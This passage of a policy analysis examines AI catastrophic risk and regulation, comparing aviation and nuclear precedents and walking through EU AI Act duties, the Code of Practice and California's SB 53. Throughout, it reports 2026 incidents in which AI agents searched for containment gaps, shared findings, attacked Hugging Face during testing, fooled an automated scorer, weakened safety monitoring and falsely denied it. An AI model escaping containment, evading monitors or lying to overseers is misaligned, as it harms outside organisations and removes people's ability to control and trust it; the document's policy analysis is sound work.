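These people have seen evidence that outsiders have not, and those who own shares in their employer could lose money if it cancelled a release. But Mills does not name them, and two dozen is a small fraction of the staff of either company. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Thallam (2026) adds in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that an engineer can sincerely believe a new model is a remarkable threat when nobody can prove or refute that beforehand, and that such claims are also good publicity.

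Insiders' reports of what they have observed are easier to check than their predictions. If an employee reports that a model hid its reasoning in a test, an inspector with access to the records can check. If the same employee says that nobody will ever be able to control such models, that is a forecast, and working at an AI company doesn't show that someone forecasts well. The same applies to executives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of civilisation-scale catastrophe, but nobody can trace that figure back to data. The Axios report therefore gives a regulator good reason to demand the test results, but it is a poor basis for estimating the risk.

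### How do nuclear and aviation regulators manage without a record?

Regulators in older industries also have to deal with disasters that are too rare to count. For large passenger aircraft, the rules say that a catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They reached that number by working backwards. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

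1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

No manufacturer could test this directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, a tenth of the limit. But correlated errors matter as much here as they do in AI. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, the chance rises to about one in ten million, 100 times the limit.

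The nuclear industry's first attempt at such a calculation was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the US government sponsored. It traced the sequences of faults that could melt a reactor core and put the risk at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers concluded that it had understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by the operators. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, so its list of ways a reactor could fail was useful even though its overall number was unreliable.

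Aviation regulators require stricter development and testing of software the worse the consequences of a fault would be, and they don't ask for a failure probability. This is probably the best precedent for AI, because it doesn't depend on how likely a failure is. Barrett and colleagues have applied a similar idea to loss of control, using a method from safety engineering that also needs no probability. It treats a company, its staff and its AI as one structure of controls and looks for ways each control could fail.

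The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Capelouto (2026) also found this in *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, after looking at old newspaper debates about nuclear power. OpenAI's agents searched for gaps in their containment, which a reactor does not do, and shared what they learned with one another, so it would be wrong to treat several layers of protection as independent. Engineers understand the physics of a meltdown, but nobody has a reliable list of the ways an AI agent could cause a catastrophe. Reactors also stay in service for decades, whereas developers replace their models within months and have to repeat much of the analysis.

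Even a mature regulatory system can fail if the regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification with flight-control software that could act on the reading of a single faulty sensor, and that software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

Saeri and colleagues note that under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would count as "intolerable" and would probably require action. The numerical comparison is fair, but those frameworks are meant to rely on engineering analysis, and a survey provides only an average of opinions.

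### Is the mechanism implausible?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep becoming more capable. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, and they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their main claim is that an AI system does not gain power just by becoming more capable, because people decide where to use it and what it can access.

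They expect those decisions to be slow. Factory owners needed almost 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. A tool for detecting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

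Slow adoption gives people time to find faults. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. Narayanan and Kapoor also see deception by AI as an engineering problem. Defenders can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to watch it, and borrow methods from ordinary computer security, such as giving a program only the access it needs.

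Their preferred policy is resilience, which means preparing to limit damage whatever its cause. It includes stronger infrastructure, early warning, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences. They think governments could not enforce such limits for long, and that the limits would leave many products dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. So they do not oppose all regulation, and several of the duties they support would be mandatory safeguards.

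This argument's weak point is its assumption that danger comes after adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had access to the main model responsible. A hospital that is cautious about adopting AI protects its patients from a bad diagnostic tool, but its caution does not stop an agent that has already reached the internet.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accepted much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now regard cyberattacks by AI agents as an urgent risk. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how AI companies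 organise their safety work.

They still hold the main thesis. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability if companies invest in it. They also believe the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, so society had a chance to react.

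The disagreement about catastrophe depends largely on whether small failures will keep coming to light before large ones. If they always do, people can learn as they go. OpenAI took more than two months to stop the activity in 2026, when its agents were making little effort to hide it from people. If the insiders are right that models conceal their reasoning, the next warning may be harder to notice.

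Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control doesn't require a misaligned AI system. As companies and governments connect AI to more important systems, they may create a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has or could gain enough access and capability for a single trigger, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, to cause a loss of control. Stix and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat.

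That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because almost anything possible becomes likely over a long enough time. The chance of at least one event in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand, and a legislator needs to know the risk over the next ten. The part of the argument about access is more useful, because a rule can limit access without anyone first settling what an AI system "wants".

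The incidents of 2026 showed that the early steps of the mechanism are real. The later steps, in which an AI system resists determined efforts to stop it and causes vast damage, remain theoretical.

### Does it distract from present harms?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophic misalignment. Attention is limited, so talk of extinction might draw it away from these problems.

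In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, in which some participants read about catastrophic risks from AI. This did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. The experiments measured public opinion, though, and parliaments and regulators may still have to choose between the two when they allocate time and money.

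Policies for the two kinds of harm sometimes conflict. Restricting access to powerful models might help to contain a dangerous system, but it would also give more power to the few companies that have them. Other policies, such as independent audits and incident reports, address both kinds of harm because they could reveal either an unsafe agent or a faulty benefits system. The objection is therefore a good reason to design duties broadly, but a weak reason to ignore loss of control.

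### Do small probabilities justify precaution?

People who take the risk seriously often argue that a low probability multiplied by an extreme harm is still a large expected loss. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI poses no risk of extinction this century, and otherwise thinks the risk is 1%. Their overall estimate is

0.1 × 1% = 0.1%

With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 million lives. On this reasoning, doubt about whether the risk is real lowers the expected loss but doesn't justify treating it as zero.

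The arithmetic can also be abused, because anyone can invent a disaster large enough to outweigh everything else. It also has to include the effects of the policy itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation could make catastrophe more likely. If a policy is equally likely to raise the risk or to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however terrible the harm would be. The argument therefore supports only safeguards that we have some reason to think would help.

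The precautionary principle allows action against a risk whose probability is unknown. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something new to show first that it is safe.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so it can forbid every option. People overlook this because they focus on whichever danger is easiest to picture. For example, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that closing reactors after the Fukushima accident led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly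 from air pollution, because fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power. A strict rule on AI could similarly delay a medical treatment or let a less careful developer abroad take the lead.

Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign probabilities and some outcomes would be disastrous, it may be sensible to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, a rule called "maximin". But in *Maximin* (2020), he warned that the rule is usually a bad guide, especially when avoiding the worst case means giving up very large benefits.

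Maximin fits AI rather badly. Testing and monitoring would make a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, so the worst case is the same with or without them, and the rule gives no reason to adopt them. It would favour only a policy that ruled out catastrophe, such as a complete worldwide halt. A halt in one country wouldn't do that, and any halt would give up benefits that might also be enormous.

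Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) compares precaution to buying an option. When a loss would be permanent and we expect to learn more, it can be worth paying something now to keep our choices open. For AI, this supports measures such as keeping records of what agents do, reporting incidents and making sure that a shutdown works. These measures cost fairly little if the risk turns out to be zero, and they would be hard to improvise if the risk turned out to be real. The argument is weaker for a long ban, which would cost much more.

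The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they wrote that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. A ban on releasing a model because strangers might misuse it restricts a company for what other people might do. A statute that makes a developer contain its own agents is also precautionary, but the developer is responsible for those agents and the legislature has followed its normal process. By the sceptics' own test, the statute therefore needs much less justification than the ban.

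## How does European Union law turn these risks into duties?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive binding law on either risk, and it addresses the two separately. Its main response to systematic error is a set of duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit. A second set addresses loss of control and covers the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models since August 2026. Lawmakers have postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so protection is currently weaker against systematic error, even though its harms are better documented.

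| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a product under the rules | Its intended use | The model's capabilities, which the Act presumes from its training computation |
| Who must comply | Mainly the system's provider, with some duties for organisations that use it | The model's provider |
| Who enforces | Mostly national authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |
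| When the duties start | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### What must the provider of a high-risk system do?

The Act lists uses of AI in eight sensitive areas, including employment, policing and public services. One listed use is deciding whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a public benefit. Suppose an agency buys a trained model that estimates whether people have received too much. The model is wrong about 30% of claimants with irregular earnings, who make up 5% of the total, and about 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is

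0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 2%

The provider could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against thresholds chosen in advance. This process is the best chance of finding the fault before release, since anyone who designs benefits software should expect irregular earnings. But the provider chooses the thresholds, and a provider that tested only average accuracy might accept 98% and miss the fault.

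Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, but sets no number. It also covers feedback loops, in which a system's mistakes affect the data it later receives. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can gradually make this data differ from the data the model learned from. However, the clause on feedback loops, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, applies only to systems that keep learning after release. It doesn't apply if the benefits model is fixed but its warnings stay on people's files and another program treats them as evidence, which is one of the main ways errors become systematic.

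Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and halting it with a stop button or similar control. The provider also has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For the benefits model, that might mean a warning that estimates for people with irregular earnings are unreliable.

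Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. An official with two minutes for each file may accept the estimate even after reading the warning, and the agency sets that workload. The Act does require the agency to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Proving that a provider had failed to make someone "aware" of the bias would be hard.

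Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the wrong debts fell mainly on one ethnic group, the provider would probably have to report them as discrimination. It is less clear whether wrong debts for people with irregular earnings would count, however many there were. The deadline is two days for a "widespread infringement", but this generally has to affect people in several member states, so a fault in one country's benefits system would not qualify.

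Two other features weaken the protection. For most of the listed uses, including benefits, the provider checks its own compliance before release, with no outside inspection required. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, even though governments ran both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits system.

### Why did the EU postpone these duties?

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of 12 months. Incident reporting under Article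 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too.

The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards were late. These standards turn phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into tests companies can carry out, and a company that meets the standards can presume it has met the corresponding duty. The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. The law as passed uses fixed dates, which at least lets companies plan.

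The wait could be much longer for systems already in use. The duties generally apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that installed the faulty benefits model in the summer of 2026 could therefore use it for about four years before the duties applied, nearly as long as Robodebt lasted.

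In the meantime, EU data protection law protects people by restricting fully automated decisions with serious effects, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration years before any high-risk duty existed. But that fine came after the damage, whereas Article 9 is meant to make providers look for faults before release.

### Which models carry systemic risk?

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Under that definition, the risk must have an impact on the EU market, either because of how widely people use the model or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

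The idea of loss of control comes from Recital 110 of the Act and does not appear in the definition. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, and events that could set off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity.

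Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training has used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate less heavily trained models too. A company can estimate the figure before training starts. For a common type of language model, a standard approximation is

6 × parameters × tokens

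Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Take an invented model called Heron, with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25

Heron's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. The developer can contest the classification by showing that Heron is less capable than the leading models. It generally can't do so by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still presents the risk.

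Article 55 then gives the developer four duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The article doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk.

### One model's path through the Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part on systemic risk. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks:

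- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation of people

Loss of control is therefore on Heron's list whether or not the developer considers it a real risk. The developer also has to look for other systemic risks and work out how each could arise. The Code directs attention to what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and systems it can access. These factors closely match the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*.

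The developer then analyzes the risk. It gives Heron an ordinary office task 200 times in a sealed test network, and Heron breaks out in six runs, or 3%. The Code normally also calls for tests by independent outside evaluators. The developer combines the results with other evidence to estimate how likely a serious loss of control is and how bad it would be.

The developer then compares the result with a limit it has already set in its safety framework. Suppose the limit for break-outs is 1%. Heron fails, so the developer can't release it as it stands. But the Code lets each developer choose its own limit, though it must explain its reasoning to the AI Office. A rival with a 5% limit could find the same model acceptable.

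Heron's developer removes network access that the task doesn't need, retrains the model and adds a monitor. It repeats the 200 runs, and nothing breaks out. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate were still 1%, the chance of 200 clean runs would be

0.99^200 ≈ 13%

The developer would need 299 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. That figure holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. OpenAI's agents were not independent in July 2026, because they shared their findings with one another.

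If the developer now accepts the risk, it writes a Model Report on its tests, safeguards and reasoning. The law firm BCLP notes that signatories must give this report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so the developer can release Heron without waiting for a reply.

The developer must keep watching for problems after release. Under the Code, it has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day rule is useful because the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The rule would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face if a model on the EU market had carried it out. But the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the breach. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role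 one day after discovering it, and most of the delay came before that discovery.

### Who signed the Code?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most of the relevant providers have signed.

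A company that does not sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, it must either follow a recognised European standard or show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. It would avoid the Code's particular method but may well face more paperwork, because it would need its own account of how it finds, measures and reduces systemic risk, and the Commission could ask it more questions than it asks a signatory.

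### How large are the fines?

The Commission can fine a model's provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can do so before anyone is harmed, which helps where lawsuits are weakest, against a company that could never pay for a catastrophe it caused.

However, the maximum depends on turnover, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. Suppose a required safeguard costs €50 million a year. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it expects the full fine whenever the Commission catches it, the safeguard is worth buying once the yearly chance of being caught exceeds

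50 / 600 ≈ 8%

For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million. Even if the company were certain to be fined that much every year, it would pay less than the safeguard costs. Small developers are also the least able to pay for the harm they might cause. The Commission's power to restrict a model or remove it from the market is probably a much stronger threat to them.

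### What has the Commission done with its powers?

Enforcement began just after the first disclosures of that summer's incidents. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Rules on fining proceedings and access to models came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

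The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed the requests but didn't name the recipients. She said some developers had not received one because they were already in close contact with the Commission (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

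The Commission's tone sharpened in September, when spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also raised the possibility of withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases. On 9 October the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special European Commission meeting on the loss-of-control incidents.

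OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that the Commission asked leading developers about outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

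In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission was therefore close to a first investigation four months after gaining its new powers. That is fairly quick for EU enforcement, but OpenAI released at least one new generation of models in the same period.

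### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

The outcome may depend on an exemption for research. The Act doesn't apply to models developed solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, as were Anthropic's models when they broke into outside organisations. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act covers these cases, as has Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

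Article 55 requires companies to deal with systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg seem to have had something like this in mind when they suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Another argument is that an unreleased model may legally count as part of a released one. The Commission treats all versions that a company develops from the same large initial training run as one model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a product already on sale in the EU, the duties might have applied to it all along.

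The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies' computers. This argument is weaker, because the companies running the tests had intended to keep them isolated. It would be odd for a test to come under the law because it was not contained, when the law should have prevented that failure.

The argument from Article 55 seems the best of the three, but it applies only to companies that already have such a model on the market. A new developer could run the same dangerous test before its first release and argue that it had no duties yet. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If it reads the exemption broadly, the Act will offer little protection against the kind of loss of control that has actually happened.

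### Did the Code neglect risks to people's rights?

In March 2025, several legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen about the Code's third draft. They complained that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, while assessing risks such as loss of control remained compulsory. They argued that the Code was meant to explain the Act and had no authority to narrow it.

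The final Code partly accommodates them. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, says signatories must list possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and society. But only the four named risks always go through the full assessment. A developer can leave bias out of that assessment if it decides that the bias in its model isn't serious enough to be systemic.

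This choice has a reasonable defence. Discrimination and data protection laws already cover many harms to people's rights, whereas hardly any older law deals with a model that escapes its developer's control. Assessing every possible harm in detail would also take staff away from work on the most severe ones.

Still, the legislators had found a gap in the treatment of systematic error. If several suppliers build on Heron and it misreads irregular incomes, each supplier has to manage the risks of its own system. None has to check whether the same people are failing elsewhere, and none has the data to do so. Heron's developer is best placed to look for a shared fault, but the Code lets it decide whether the risk belongs on its list.

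### How much uncertainty do companies face?

Industry's main complaint is that the rules are unclear. When Meta refused to sign the Code, it cited legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

Those who wanted a delay had a good case on high-risk systems. The standards were late, and so was the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission had planned to publish it in February 2026 but released only a draft for consultation in May, less than three months before the duties were then due to start. A company can't sensibly test for "appropriate" accuracy without knowing what that means for a hiring tool or a loan model.

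The complaint is weaker for general-purpose models. Companies can calculate whether a model will pass 10^25 operations, and they had the Code a year before the Commission could fine anyone. The Code leaves them to judge how much risk is acceptable, but a fixed limit for break-outs would have been largely guesswork in 2025. Some of this uncertainty comes from the flexibility companies themselves wanted.

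### Where do general-purpose agents fit?

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules on both systems and models can apply to an agent, but describes the Commission's thinking as "only preliminary". Which system rules apply depends on the agent's intended use, while the model rules depend on the model it contains.

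Under the draft guidelines, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service won't be enough if the advertising shows the system sorting job applications. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this requirement may be hard to meet, since many companies promote their general-purpose systems for recruitment or government work. If the final guidelines keep this rule, many general-purpose agents could come under Articles 9, 14 and 15 from December 2027.

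An agent with a narrower purpose can fall outside those duties and still be just as hard to control. Managing email isn't a listed use, so an assistant sold only for that wouldn't need the stop button required by Article 14, even if it could delete its owner's whole inbox. The model it runs on might carry systemic risk, but Article 55 covers large-scale harm, which wouldn't include the loss of one inbox.

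The larger gap concerns companies that build powerful agents from other companies' models. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Heron, that threshold would be 6 × 10^24 operations. A business that connects Heron to its payment system and lets it work unsupervised uses no training computation, so it would normally not take on those duties, even though it may add more risk than months of further training would.

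## What do California, New York and Illinois require of AI developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier models. These laws mostly concern catastrophes, whereas the EU regulates both loss of control and systematic error in a single act. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. California's SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish a framework and follow it, but largely lets them decide how safe their models have to be.

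### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt was stricter. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. It would also have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. In the most serious cases, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for a repeat violation.

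Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a small, specialised model may be as dangerous as a large one, so a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting.

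Size is a rough measure, but that is as good a reason for covering more models as for covering none. The argument about context is right for systematic error, because the harm from a flaw in a benefits model depends on what an agency does with the output. It fits loss of control less well, since a law based only on how customers use a model would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

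### From an expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend an approach. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which developers disclose more about their safety practices, outsiders check those disclosures, and the state protects whistleblowers and collects incident reports.

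*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to implement the law, explains that legislators risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A law that produces evidence is meant to ease this dilemma, because companies hold most of the technical knowledge and the state can use what they disclose to write better rules later.

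Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July 2025 he announced amendments that drew on the report, in a press release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the technology industry's lobbying had weakened the bill and that it had lost provisions on safety and liability before it became law.

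SB 53 still uses size to decide which models it covers. Newsom therefore seems to have objected less to the threshold than to the duties attached to it. The law does require California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

### Whom does SB 53 cover?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so Heron, the invented model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the EU rules on systemic risk but not under SB 53. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

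The law is concerned with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight
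- evading the control of its developer or user

The third item makes loss of control part of the statute itself, whereas the EU Act mentions it only in the preamble. California's version covers a broad range of behaviour but sets a high threshold for harm. A model qualifies if it escapes and causes $2 billion of damage, even if people regain control within an hour. One that escapes permanently and does nothing would qualify only if it posed a foreseeable risk of harm on that scale.

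### What must a safety framework contain?

A large frontier developer has to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- what it does when a model reaches a threshold
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased models
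- the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight

When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's law is clearer than the EU's on this point, because the EU's research exemption makes it unclear how far its rules apply to a model that a company is still testing.

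However, the duty to "describe" an approach can be fairly easy to satisfy. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that breaks out of its test environment in more than 1% of trials, and another promises only to take break-outs into account. If both release a model that breaks out in 3% of trials, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Because precise promises carry more legal risk, companies have a reason to make vague ones.

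A company can also weaken its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Publicity may still deter some changes, because journalists, customers and rivals can compare the old and new versions.

### Which incidents must developers report?

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

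- access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their theft or alteration, without authorization and with death or injury as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce that behaviour

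The attack on Hugging Face probably met none of these definitions. Nobody died or was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents used deception, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and they made little effort to hide from people. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the gap a mistake.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one had then falsely denied it. This behaviour is closer to the fourth kind, but the company could argue that it didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The developer first judges whether it has to report a case, so the state may never learn of one it leaves out.

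This is a serious flaw in a law meant mainly to produce evidence. The most informative incident of its first year became public because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and both companies chose to disclose it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026.

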